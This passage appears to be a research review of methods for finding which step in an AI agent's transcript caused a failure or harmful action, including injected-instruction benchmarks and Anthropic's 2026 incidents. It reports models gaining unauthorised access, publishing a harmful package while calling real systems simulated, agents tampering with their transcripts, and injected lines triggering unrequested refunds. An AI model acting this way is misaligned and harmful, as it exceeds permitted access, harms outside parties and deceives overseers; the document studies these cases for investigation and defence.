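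Newer models do better, but the result depends heavily on how they read the transcript. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B either read the whole transcript at once or go through it step by step and stop at the first step they labelled decisive. The table gives the range across the three models. The last column is for ReCast itself, a small network trained to find the error from a language model's internal representations.

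| Benchmark | Random step | Whole transcript | Step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, software-built teams | 16% | 22–27% | 30–32% | 45% |
| Who&When, hand-designed team | 6% | 3–18% | 17–21% | 33% |
| AFTraj-2K | 11% | 19–30% | 52–54% | 84% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | 26% | 21–33% | 60–64% | 91% |

The jump in the last row doesn't mean that the problem is nearly solved. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error, so the labels are more reliable than a reader's judgement. But the text runs average only about six steps, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and two of the three models did no better when they read the whole transcript.

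These accuracy figures don't show whether the models' wrong answers fall early or late. But going step by step favors early answers, because a false alarm ends the search. If a model wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, it has a 90% chance of reaching an error at step 3, but only a 38% chance of reaching one at step 20. This may be one reason the procedure does so well on short runs.

A map of how a failure spread might help a language model find the step that caused it, but the model still has to choose the right step on that map. *DeFA* (2026) has a language model draw such a map before it names a step. In one example, one agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. The labelled error is step 16. A method that assigned all the blame to the start of this chain would name step 12, where nothing had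 gone wrong.

### When the benchmark rewards a position

A method can also do well because its preference for some positions happens to match the labels. StepFinder, a small network that Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, trained to score the steps of failed runs, has such a preference in its formula. For step *t* of a run with *T* steps, it adds

γ · b_t, where b_t = −(t − 1)/(T − 1)

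StepFinder subtracts nothing from the first step's score and γ from the last step's. With γ = 0.4, the value used for the software-built teams, step 3 of a ten-step run gets a probability 1.25 times as high as step 8 if the two would otherwise score equally. Zhu and colleagues added this position bias deliberately, reasoning that errors usually start early and that networks tend to select the more conspicuous steps that follow instead.

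The preference raised accuracy from 26.98% to 29.63% on the runs by software-built teams and from 20.11% to 22.99% on those by the hand-designed team. That is about three more correct answers out of 126 and fewer than two out of 58. In both groups, the labelled errors fall about a third of the way through the run on average, so a mild preference for early steps would help even if Zhu and colleagues' explanation were wrong. They also tuned γ separately for each group, which fits the preference more closely to where that group's errors fall.

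The same preference would do harm on the failed runs that Naagarajan and Streif (2026) collected for *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They ran agents on simulated airline and shop service desks and looked for the action after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In the others the agent gave up, and by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up, which is near the end. Always naming the last step is right in 67% to 96% of cases across their data, but its accuracy falls to near chance on the failures with a confirmed decisive action. They therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position alone. None of the methods they tested beat that rule on the runs where the agent gave up.

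Correcting for position still leaves other shortcuts. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step of a run separately, so it can't trace influence between steps. It found 95% of the injected errors in one of the agent systems in Who&When Pro and all of them in another. The wording of the injected steps therefore helps identify them, and this may account for part of the 91% scored by ReCast, which Jin and colleagues trained on runs from the same benchmark. On AFTraj, which mixes injected errors with natural ones, a similar classifier tied with GPT-4.1 overall. It scored higher on the injected errors (66% against 48%) but much lower on the natural ones (20% against 55%).

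In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the injected error, so the last step with any reasoning was the correct answer 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained four judges on those labels, and all scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, the judges' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, and every answer that became wrong named a step after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, scored below 60% before the change, but their accuracy fell by at most 9 points.

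## How accuracy changes with distance in agent transcripts

Most benchmarks of failed runs give one accuracy figure for all distances. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Huawei published a benchmark that separates causes immediately before an action from causes further back, and covers successful actions as well as harmful ones. They tested leave-one-out and incremental scoring, and both found distant causes less often than immediate ones. Position bias could produce this drop, but so could the transcripts or the labels.

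### The transcripts and their labels

The 1,351 transcripts come from three tests of agent security, AgentDojo, Agent3Sigma Stage and Agent3Sigma Canary. Stage has longer conversations in which an attack can build up over several turns, and Canary gives agents real tools and files. Chen and colleagues divide the target actions into 409 task-aligned actions, which advance what the user asked for, 532 unsafe actions and 410 safety refusals.

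| Behaviour | Source | Transcripts | Mean length | Median distance | Mean distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | AgentDojo | 409 | 6.6 | 3 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Unsafe | AgentDojo | 231 | 9.2 | 2 | 2.8 | 13 |
| Unsafe | Stage | 187 | 21.7 | 1 | 2.8 | 17 |
| Unsafe | Canary | 114 | 13.3 | 3 | 3.9 | 13 |
| Refusal | Stage | 309 | 19.3 | 1 | 2.9 | 23 |
| Refusal | Canary | 101 | 7.9 | 2 | 2.4 | 14 |

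Lengths and distances are in components. The longest transcript has 97 components, but in every row about 90% of causes lie within seven components of the action, so the benchmark has few very distant causes.

Chen and colleagues used a language model to help label the transcripts. Each label identifies the action to explain and the single earlier component judged to be its root cause. A program checked that the cause came before the action, a language model checked the label against the definitions, and labels that failed went through another round. People also reviewed the labels. The procedure doesn't include rerunning the agent without the labelled component, so each label is a reader's judgement rather than a measurement of the component's effect.

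In one published example, an agent discloses banking records because of an instruction stored in its memory, and that instruction is labeled as the cause. In another, an agent completes the user's task despite an injected instruction, and the user's original request is labeled as the cause.

### Near and distant causes

The table gives Hit@1 for the 1,349 transcripts in the evaluation.

| Behaviour | Distance | Cases | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
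|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | 1 | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Task-aligned | 2 or more | 292 | 12.0% | 46.9% |
| Unsafe | 1 | 189 | 85.2% | 41.3% |
| Unsafe | 2 or more | 342 | 36.8% | 30.1% |
| Refusal | 1 | 205 | 94.6% | 18.0% |
| Refusal | 2 or more | 204 | 44.6% | 12.7% |

On unsafe actions and refusals, leave-one-out loses more than half its accuracy when the cause is not adjacent to the action. Incremental scoring loses between a quarter and a third of its accuracy, but it is much less accurate than leave-one-out when the cause is adjacent.

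The perfect scores on nearby task-aligned actions are weak evidence of accurate attribution. In these cases the agent typically acts right after the user's request, so the only candidates are the request and the system prompt. Guessing at random would be right half the time, and a perfect score shows only that the request scored higher than the system prompt.

The other task-aligned actions are harder to explain. The published averages imply a mean of at most about eight components across these 292 transcripts. A random choice among the components before the action would then be right at least 14% of the time, so leave-one-out's 12.0% is no better than guessing. Yet its mean reciprocal rank on these cases is 0.512, which is possible only if the labelled cause came second in at least two-thirds of the misses. The component ranked first in those misses may have been the latest lookup, which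 would put the credit too late, or the system prompt, which would put it too early. The accuracy figures would be the same in either case.

Distance is also confounded with the source of the transcripts. Among unsafe actions, Canary has the most distant causes and the lowest leave-one-out accuracy, 32.5% compared with about 60% for the other two sources. But differences between sources can't explain most of the drop in accuracy with distance. Even if all of leave-one-out's misses on Canary were at distance 2 or more and all its hits were at distance 1, its accuracy on the other two sources would still be 82% at distance 1 and 48% further back.

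### Always naming the last component

Chen and colleagues don't compare their methods with a rule based on position alone, but their case counts are enough to calculate how accurate such a rule would be. A rule that always names the component just before the action is right whenever the distance is 1. The second column below shows the calculated accuracy of this rule, and the other two show the published results.

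| Behaviour | Last component | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | 28.6% (117 of 409) | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe | 35.6% (189 of 531) | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 50.1% (205 of 409) | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 37.9% (511 of 1,349) | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Overall, incremental scoring does slightly worse than a rule that ignores the content of the transcript. It does much better than the rule on task-aligned actions, about as well on unsafe ones and far worse on refusals. Leave-one-out beats the rule on all three kinds of action.

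The comparison uses only one rule. If the labelled cause of a task-aligned action is usually the user's first message, as in the published example, a rule that always names that message could score very well on those cases. Some of incremental scoring's 62.1% might then reflect a bias toward early text that happens to match the labels. The published counts measure distance back from the action rather than from the start of the transcript, so they can't show whether this is the case.

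Leave-one-out beats incremental scoring overall because it finds more of the adjacent causes, 472 of 511 compared with 232. The two methods find similar numbers of the 838 more distant causes, 252 for leave-one-out and 266 for incremental scoring, but their results differ by type of action. At these distances, leave-one-out does better on unsafe actions and refusals but much worse on task-aligned actions.

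When the true cause is at distance 1, any wrong answer must be earlier in the transcript. Incremental scoring makes 279 such errors and leave-one-out makes 39. Both methods give the last component the same score, so their scores differ only on the earlier text.

Refusals account for 168 of those 279 errors. The mean reciprocal rank for adjacent refusals is 0.554, which implies that in at least 73% of these refusal errors only one earlier component outscored the cause. That component could plausibly be the opening one, as with the Granite proxy. If it was each time, excluding it would raise incremental scoring's accuracy on adjacent refusals from 18% to about 78%.

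### Steps that spread an attack and steps that carry it out

For some unsafe actions, Chen and colleagues also labelled other components that contributed. The attack chain consists of the components that spread the attacker's influence, and the execution chain consists of those that carried out the harmful act. In one example, the attack chain is several turns of conversation that build up a pretext, the primary cause is a later instruction from the user, and the execution chain is the tool calls that then lead to the credentials.

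The chains average about one and a half components. Recall@3 is the share of a chain's components that a method ranks among its top three.

| Source | Attack chain, leave-one-out | Attack chain, incremental | Execution chain, leave-one-out | Execution chain, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 23.3% | 0% | 80.4% | 42.0% |
| Stage | 21.4% | 46.9% | 63.5% | 26.1% |
| Canary | 29.2% | 62.5% | 89.7% | 66.0% |

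In all three sources, leave-one-out finds most of the steps that carried out the act but few of those that spread the attack. Incremental scoring has no consistent gap between the two. It does better on execution chains in AgentDojo, better on attack chains in Stage, and nearly equally well on both in Canary. When the sources are weighted by number of transcripts, leave-one-out averages 23% on attack chains and 77% on execution chains, compared with 37% and 42% for incremental scoring.

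Only 12 Canary transcripts and 30 AgentDojo transcripts have an attack chain. Even so, both methods do poorly on AgentDojo, given that three components picked at random from a transcript of average length would include about 37% of the chain.

An investigator who used leave-one-out on an attack like the one with the pretext would probably see the tool calls ranked near the top and miss the conversation that led to them, because deleting one turn of the pretext leaves the others in place.

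### Bias, direct effects or labels

Chen and colleagues did not measure how much each component influenced the action, so these results do not establish position bias in the sense of unequal scores for equal influence. The pattern still favours some explanations over others.

Leave-one-out may be measuring direct effects correctly, since the agent has often repeated a distant cause by the time it acts. That would explain both the weak results on attack chains and the size of the drop in accuracy. Leave-one-out loses about twice as large a proportion of its accuracy as the other method does, whereas one might expect similar proportions if unreliable labels or additional candidates were the whole explanation.

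Incremental scoring does badly on causes adjacent to the action because it has often already assigned the credit to earlier text. A different problem lowers its accuracy on more distant causes. Its accuracy may therefore look fairly level across distances, so the smaller drop is not evidence of a smaller bias.

Having more candidates probably makes attribution harder too, but it can't be the main difficulty for leave-one-out on refusals. Leave-one-out found 94.6% of the causes at distance 1, even though at least three-quarters of those refusals come from Stage, where the median transcript has 18 components. Shorter Stage transcripts may be overrepresented among these cases, however, and the benchmark doesn't report lengths and distances together.

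The labels may also identify a different kind of cause than leave-one-out does. A reader asked for the root cause of a bank transfer will tend to name the request to send money, while leave-one-out may give a higher score to the lookup that returned the account number. Chen and colleagues accept that some of their transcripts allow other plausible explanations. Readers also often disagree about longer runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people mark the earliest decisive error in failed runs averaging 156 steps. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart.

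A preference for nearby text can also be right. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, studied 341 steps at which a coding agent turned to something it had not visited before, such as a new file. Earlier tool outputs had mentioned the target in 68.9% of cases, and the latest output alone had mentioned it in 50.1%. Giving recent mentions more weight raised the share of targets among the top three guesses from 19.4% to 30.8%. These results show that recent output predicts the next step, but they don't show that it causes it. Still, Kamp and colleagues could expect an unbiased method to spread credit evenly over texts in which they had balanced the positions, and that expectation does not carry over to transcripts like these.

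On this evidence, leave-one-out's drop in accuracy seems to come more from measuring direct effects correctly than from a fault in the scores, although the labels probably contribute. Incremental scoring's errors on adjacent refusals look more like a real position bias towards early text. Chen and colleagues don't report the positions of the wrong answers, which would test both conclusions.

### What other studies add

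The Huawei benchmark has no results for attention or gradients, and Liu and colleagues give no breakdown of their gradient results by distance.

The closest results for attention come from Jin and colleagues, who tested MASPrism. This method looks for steps to which the model assigns low probability and follows attention weights back from them. On the failed runs of software-built teams in Who&When, it found the labelled error 33.9% of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing. On Who&When Pro it found the error only 10.9% of the time, compared with 25.7% for random guessing. To score so far below chance, MASPrism must favour the wrong steps, and position could be part of the reason. Always naming the first step is right only 7.4% of the time on Who&When Pro, so a strong preference for the beginning would lower accuracy. Jin and colleagues don't report which steps MASPrism chose.

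*LongRCA Bench* includes long transcripts among its 1,140 failed runs. The median error comes 48 steps before the end, and 28.4% of errors have more than 100 steps after them. All the methods tested used language models to read the log, and most followed a set procedure. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the whole log at once, it found 21.4% of errors in runs of 10 to 63 steps and 1.9% in runs of more than 220. The best procedure, which first retrieves suspicious steps and then compares them with earlier instructions, fell from 34.8% to 23.6% between the same two groups, but its results were lowest in runs of intermediate length.

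Within each source of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent decline in accuracy as the number of steps after the error grew. This suggests a long log can be hard to search even when the error is near the end, though the runs of different lengths also came from different tasks. They measured distance from the error to the end of the log, not to a particular action, so their result isn't directly comparable with the Huawei figures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark of failed runs, reports that the accuracy of automated attribution depends heavily on where the step is.

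Controlled planting exists too, but Guo and colleagues used it to measure the agents' behaviour, without testing whether attribution scores followed it.

### An experiment with planted causes

The missing test would put the same cause at known distances in long transcripts and compare its scores with its measured influence.

Suppose a user gives the shop's agent a list of 80 orders to look up before it writes a report. The delivery notes for one order contain a planted instruction to refund that order after the last lookup. The lookups don't depend on one another, so investigators can move that order up or down the list without making the transcript incoherent. The number of candidates stays the same, and so does the position of the target action, because the refund comes after the last lookup.

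The experiment would vary four things:

- The planted line is at distance 1, 4, 16 or 64.
- The delivery notes contain either the planted line or an ordinary sentence of the same length.
- The wording of the line is either firm or mild, which gives two levels of influence.
- At the three longer distances, the transcript either has no further mention of the refund or has a note by the agent, straight after the planted line, that a refund is due later. The note replaces one lookup and uses wording the agent produced itself in an earlier run.

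Fifty such scenarios, with different tools and actions, would keep the results from depending on one shop. The acting model should be open, so that investigators can compute attention and gradients on the model that made the decision. For each condition they would take three measurements:

1. To get the direct effect, they hold the transcript fixed and sample the next action 40 times per scenario, once with the planted line and once with the ordinary sentence. The direct effect is the difference between the two refund rates.
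2. To get the total effect, they restart the agent just after it has read the delivery notes, let it finish the lookups, and compare the same two rates. Every run has then read the text, so runs that end early can't make a late position look weak.
3. They compute each method's score for every component, always for the same refund call. They record the planted line's score, the scores of the ordinary lookups, and the position of whichever component ranks first.

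The ordinary sentence serves the same purpose as the control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). That study planted text in retrieved documents, measured how often a model cited those documents, and subtracted how often it cited them without the planted text.

With 50 scenarios and 40 samples per scenario, each rate is based on 2,000 samples. The margin of error on a difference between two rates would be about three percentage points if all scenarios behaved alike, but it will be wider because they will differ. A strong planted instruction helps because its effect is easier to detect. In their study of coding agents, He and colleagues ran 8 continuations from each of 190 points, but the effects of ordinary steps were still too weak to locate.

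Investigators should decide what counts as position bias before they see the scores. One reasonable rule would be to call a method biased if the line's influence at two distances is equal to within five percentage points but the average score the method gives the line differs by more than a quarter, with a confidence interval that excludes zero difference. They should use half the samples to pick distances where the influence matches and the other half to check the match, since chance alone will make some unequal influences look equal.

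| Direct effect as distance grows | Total effect | Score for the planted line | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Level | Falls | Bias towards recent text |
| Level | Level | Rises | Bias towards early text |
| Falls | Level | Falls with the direct effect | Correct for direct effects, too low for total effects |
| Falls | Falls | Falls with both | The model really uses distant text less |

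The ordinary lookups also work as a filler test, as long as replacing one doesn't change the refund rate. This second check is especially useful for leave-one-out, because the first check, which swaps out the planted line to measure its direct effect, is close to what leave-one-out already does.

Comparing the transcript with and without the agent's note would test the explanation for the Huawei results. If leave-one-out missed distant causes in those results because later text repeated them, its score for the planted line should follow the direct effect in both versions and be much lower when the note is present. If the score falls with distance even without the note, while the refund rates stay level, repetition can't explain the drop.

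## Using these methods to investigate an incident

The longest transcript in Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 97 components, and transcripts of real incidents can be far longer. In 2026, four of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, in seven runs that each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The most serious run has about 1,880 actions. With that many candidates, even a method with no position bias could easily miss the cause.

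In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic published two main explanations within six weeks, and in the second it withdrew a central claim of the first.

### What the models said they believed

Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July, a week after the review of the transcripts began. It explained the models' behaviour largely by what they had written in their reasoning. Because the models had mostly called the systems they reached part of the exercise, Anthropic concluded that they believed this. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models themselves would be disposed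 to act against their developers' intentions.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two suspected faults in the models but left open whether they had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. Anthropic's full analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September. In it, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now described biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

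One hopeful observation from July also looked weaker. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and Anthropic had cautiously noted that this fitted a pattern of newer models behaving better. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the early stop in the recorded run was probably luck. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions, but its decisions may well not be independent.

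### Tool outputs without their context

In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package to a public repository while repeatedly calling its surroundings simulated. To find out whether the signs of a real system were weak or the model was misreading them, Anthropic showed each tool output, without the preceding transcript, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly judged three outputs (1%) that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

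The test separates a text's content from the earlier transcript's effect on how the model interprets it, whereas attribution scores mix the two. For example, deleting a tool output may hardly change the next action because the output contains nothing important, or because it contains a clear warning that the model explains away based on what it read or wrote earlier. Leave-one-out gives a low score in both cases. If a fresh copy of the model recognises the warning, that rules out the first explanation.

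The gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the effect, though. The fresh copies had to answer the question, whereas it came up only sometimes in the acting model's output. The figures also seem to cover only part of the run, since three cases are 1% of about 300 actions and the run had 1,880. The missing context included the statement that there was no internet access, which gave even a careful reader some reason to suspect a simulation.

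The same test is fairer for the internal research model, because it covers a part of the run where the model was examining whether the internet was real. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be real, compared with 31% for the original model during the run.

Neither comparison identifies which part of the context changed the judgement. To find out, an investigator could restore the context in stages, first the prompt, then the earlier tool outputs, and finally the model's own reasoning. If the judgement shifts as soon as the prompt is restored, the influence comes from the start of the transcript. If it shifts only when the reasoning is restored, the influence comes from the model's own text.

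### Edits that changed the action, and edits that did not

Anthropic also edited the Mythos 5 transcript and let the model continue for five turns from either action 58, before it had done any harm, or action 67, just before it committed to its plan. With stronger evidence of a real system at action 67, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%. After a more explicit edit, one line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model dropped the original plan in every rerun, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

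These results fit a model that gives little weight to possible harm until the harm is beyond doubt. They also fit a model that writes that a target "might" be real but still treats the simulation as more likely. The edits don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that changes in the model's statements don't reliably predict changes in its actions.

Edits distinguished more clearly between two explanations for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company. A record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it had grounds to think it was authorised. Scoring each component of the original transcript could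 not have shown this, because the original transcript contained no statement that access was forbidden.

Missing text was important in the other incidents too. None of the prompts limited where the models could search. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its original target. An attribution method can only divide credit among components already in the transcript, so investigators also have to test what happens when they add an instruction.

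One experiment measured a position effect directly. Anthropic inserted a reminder to Mythos 5 that only the named systems were in scope, at different distances before a harmful action:

| Model turns between reminder and action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

If an attribution method gave the reminder less credit at a distance of three turns, that would reflect the model's behaviour here, not a bias in the method. But distance may not be what weakened the reminder's effect. If the recorded turns were left unchanged, they contained examples of the model ignoring the reminder, and each additional turn strengthened that precedent. Placing neutral turns between the reminder and the action instead would help separate the two effects.

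The reruns have other limits. In reruns that lasted several turns, a Claude model invented the tool outputs. Many of the transcripts still contained earlier harmful steps, which may have encouraged the model to take more. Language models also graded the results, and researchers could not check every grade, so Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

### Follow-up questions and activations

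Researchers also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers soon after it committed to its plan, but in about 15% by action 250. The rate fell to nearly zero after the software replaced older text with a summary at about action 870, then rose to about 40% after a second summary at about action 1,690. The changes after each summary suggest that the answers depended on how the context presented earlier events as well as on the evidence itself.

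The wording of the question also affected the answers. The model normally admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question included a promise that operators would not read the reply. An investigator who asks only one version of a question therefore can't treat the answer as the model's settled belief.

Anthropic looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down, using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. A second tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a control. Anthropic called this evidence weak because the first tool can invent things and the second returns only single-word scores.

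The company trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is odd, given that the models' own statements had misled the company in July. The edited reruns are better evidence of what influenced an action because they don't depend on the model's explanations being accurate or complete.

### Outside investigations

Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate for an initial eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff. METR had apparently published no findings on these incidents by early December 2026. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can test its conclusions about that run.

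A separate incident provides a rate across comparable runs, which a single transcript can't. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35% for the underlying rate. An investigator who read only one of those nine transcripts could easily have looked for something unusual in it to explain the actions, even though the model takes such actions in perhaps a fifth of runs.

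METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers another case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 7% of the transcripts examined were false in places because agents had tampered with them, though only on a small scale. The data also lacked some of the agents' activity, and there was so much text that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the work.

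### What to save

Most of the tests in these investigations need the exact input to each model call. A list of messages isn't enough. After the first summary in the Mythos 5 run, for example, an investigator with only the list might assume that the model could still read everything it had written at action 67. A useful record contains:

- the full input to every call, including the system prompt, tool definitions and summaries, and the input to the calls that wrote the summaries
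- the model version, its settings, and its reasoning and token probabilities where the provider returns them
- every tool call with its unedited output and time
- snapshots of the files, databases and other state that the agent could change.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models take harmful actions, lists the message history and file snapshots as the minimum needed to repeat an incident.

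The agent must not be able to alter the record, as METR's findings show. Companies also need to keep transcripts that nobody has flagged. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Its first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the fourth incident turned up in that set in August.

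### A working procedure

With the record secured, an investigation can go through five steps.

1. *State the question and the target action.* Mythos 5 committed to its plan at about action 67 and published the package at about action 1,400. If the target is the publication, whatever prompted the plan lies more than 1,300 actions back, behind a long series of preparations. Investigating the decision and its execution separately makes the first distance much shorter. The question should also specify whether it concerns a direct or a total effect, and whether it asks for an influence, an error or the origin of a detail.

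2. *Collect candidates with methods that lean in opposite directions.* Leave-one-out tends to favour late text when the agent has repeated an earlier reason, and incremental scoring tends to favour early text. An investigator can take the top few components from each. If both methods rank the same component highly, its position is a less likely explanation. Reading adds further candidates, and it is worth reading the transcript once with the agent's reasoning and once without. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when it could not, because the reasoning had persuaded it that the environment was simulated. With the internal research model, however, the monitor relied on the reasoning to recognise the harm.

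3. *Remove repeated statements together.* Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 actions, so deleting the original statement from the prompt would leave a great many echoes. A transcript of 1,880 components has nearly 1.8 million pairs, too many to test, but an investigator can search for passages that repeat or paraphrase each candidate and delete them as a group. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists missed interactions of this kind among the common errors of such experiments.

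4. *Edit the suspected source and rerun the agent.* The reruns should start before any later step that the source could have influenced, and the investigator should compare them with unedited reruns from the same point. A neutral edit is a useful second control. When Anthropic started the internal research model's reasoning with a neutral sentence, the share of reruns in which it stopped rose from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting any text at all may have some effect. Edits of different strengths help too. In one case in the same essay, an agent bypassed a check that required it to fix many coding errors. The researchers suspected that it was avoiding the work, and it did bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix.

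5. *Report the size of the effect, its interval and a comparison with position alone.* In the refund run, the injected line's total effect of 59 percentage points, based on 100 reruns of each version, has a 95% interval from about 48 to 68. That interval applies to reruns from one point in one transcript, and a thousand more from the same point would not show how the agent behaves elsewhere. For the comparison with position, the investigator can apply the attribution method to 50 ordinary actions by the same agent. If it names the last component for 45 of them, naming the last component again is weak evidence about the incident.

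For a long run, the restart points in step 4 need planning. At 100 reruns each, testing all 1,880 actions would take 188,000 reruns. Repeatedly halving the stretch that contains the change takes about 11 restart points, or 1,100 reruns. Halving works well if one step accounts for most of the change, but in most of the failed runs that Shen and colleagues studied, no single step did.

### How position bias can misdirect the blame

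An investigator who relied on the leave-one-out ranking from the earlier removal example would blame the order number lookup, a harmless tool. If the investigator excluded the lookup because it only supplied a number, they would instead blame the agent for deciding on a refund by itself. The shop might then restrict the lookup or change the model but leave the injected line in the delivery notes, where the next agent could read it.

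A method biased toward earlier text leads to different mistakes. If incremental scoring attributed the refund mostly to the system prompt, the shop might rewrite instructions that already discouraged it.

The customer could also get the blame. Suppose the customer had complained about the delay, raising the refund's probability from 0.005 to 0.15, and the injected line had then raised it to 0.90. Incremental scoring gives the complaint 3.40 and the line 1.79. But if the probability would still have been 0.88 without the complaint, the complaint made almost no difference once the line was there. An investigator could check this with three sets of reruns, editing the complaint in one, the delivery notes in another, and both in the third.

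### What each level of access allows

| Access | Available tests | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model | Attention, gradients, activations, removal tests and reruns | Outside conditions that nobody saved |
| Interface only | Edited reruns, repeated sampling, follow-up questions, and fresh copies that read single outputs | Internal activity, and often token probabilities and full reasoning |
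| Logs only | Tracing where words first appear, checking what the model could read, and scores from a proxy model | How often the agent would have acted otherwise |

An investigator with only interface access can still run the most informative test, the edited rerun, as long as the provider still offers the same model version. Removal tests are harder without token probabilities, because the investigator has to sample repeatedly and count how often the action occurs. In the refund run, deleting the delivery notes lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.88. The investigator would need about 3,800 samples of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Deleting both the delivery notes and the agent's note lowered the probability to 0.02, and a few dozen samples would be enough to detect that drop.

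With logs alone, an investigator can be most confident about which passages did not directly affect a step. If the full inputs show that a passage was not in the model's context at that step, it had no direct effect, though it could still have affected the step indirectly through a summary or the agent's notes. Proxy scores can suggest which passages to examine, but the proxy's position bias may differ from the agent's. Even closely related models can react differently to the same text. When Anthropic gave nine models the Mythos 5 transcript up to action 67, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always held back.

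### Wording the findings

The wording of a finding should match the test behind it. The table uses the numbers from the refund run:

| Evidence | What a report can state | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| The order number first appears in component 8 | The number was visible there before the refund | The lookup caused the refund |
| The agent wrote that a refund was due | The agent gave this as its reason | The agent believed it |
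| Attention or gradients rank component 3 first | This method, on this model, makes component 3 a candidate | The agent acted because of component 3 |
| Deleting the delivery notes lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 | They had little direct effect with the later text in place | They had little influence on the run |
| Deleting the delivery notes and the agent's note lowers it to 0.02 | The refund depended on at least one of the two | The injected line started it |
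| Ordinary delivery notes lower the refund rate from 60% to 1% | The original notes had a large total effect | They were the only cause |
| Activations suggest doubt | The readings are consistent with doubt that the agent did not express | The agent knew what it was doing |

To attribute the last effect but one to the injected line, the ordinary notes must differ from the originals only in that line. If they do, and the reruns used the same model version as the incident, the main finding could read:

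"The agent issued a refund that the customer had not requested. An injected line in the delivery notes made this much more likely. The agent issued a refund in 60 of 100 reruns with the line, compared with 1 of 100 with an ordinary sentence in its place (a difference of 59 percentage points, 95% interval 48 to 68). Deleting only the delivery notes from the finished transcript had almost no effect, because the agent's later note repeated the injected request. The tests covered one model version and one wording of the line."
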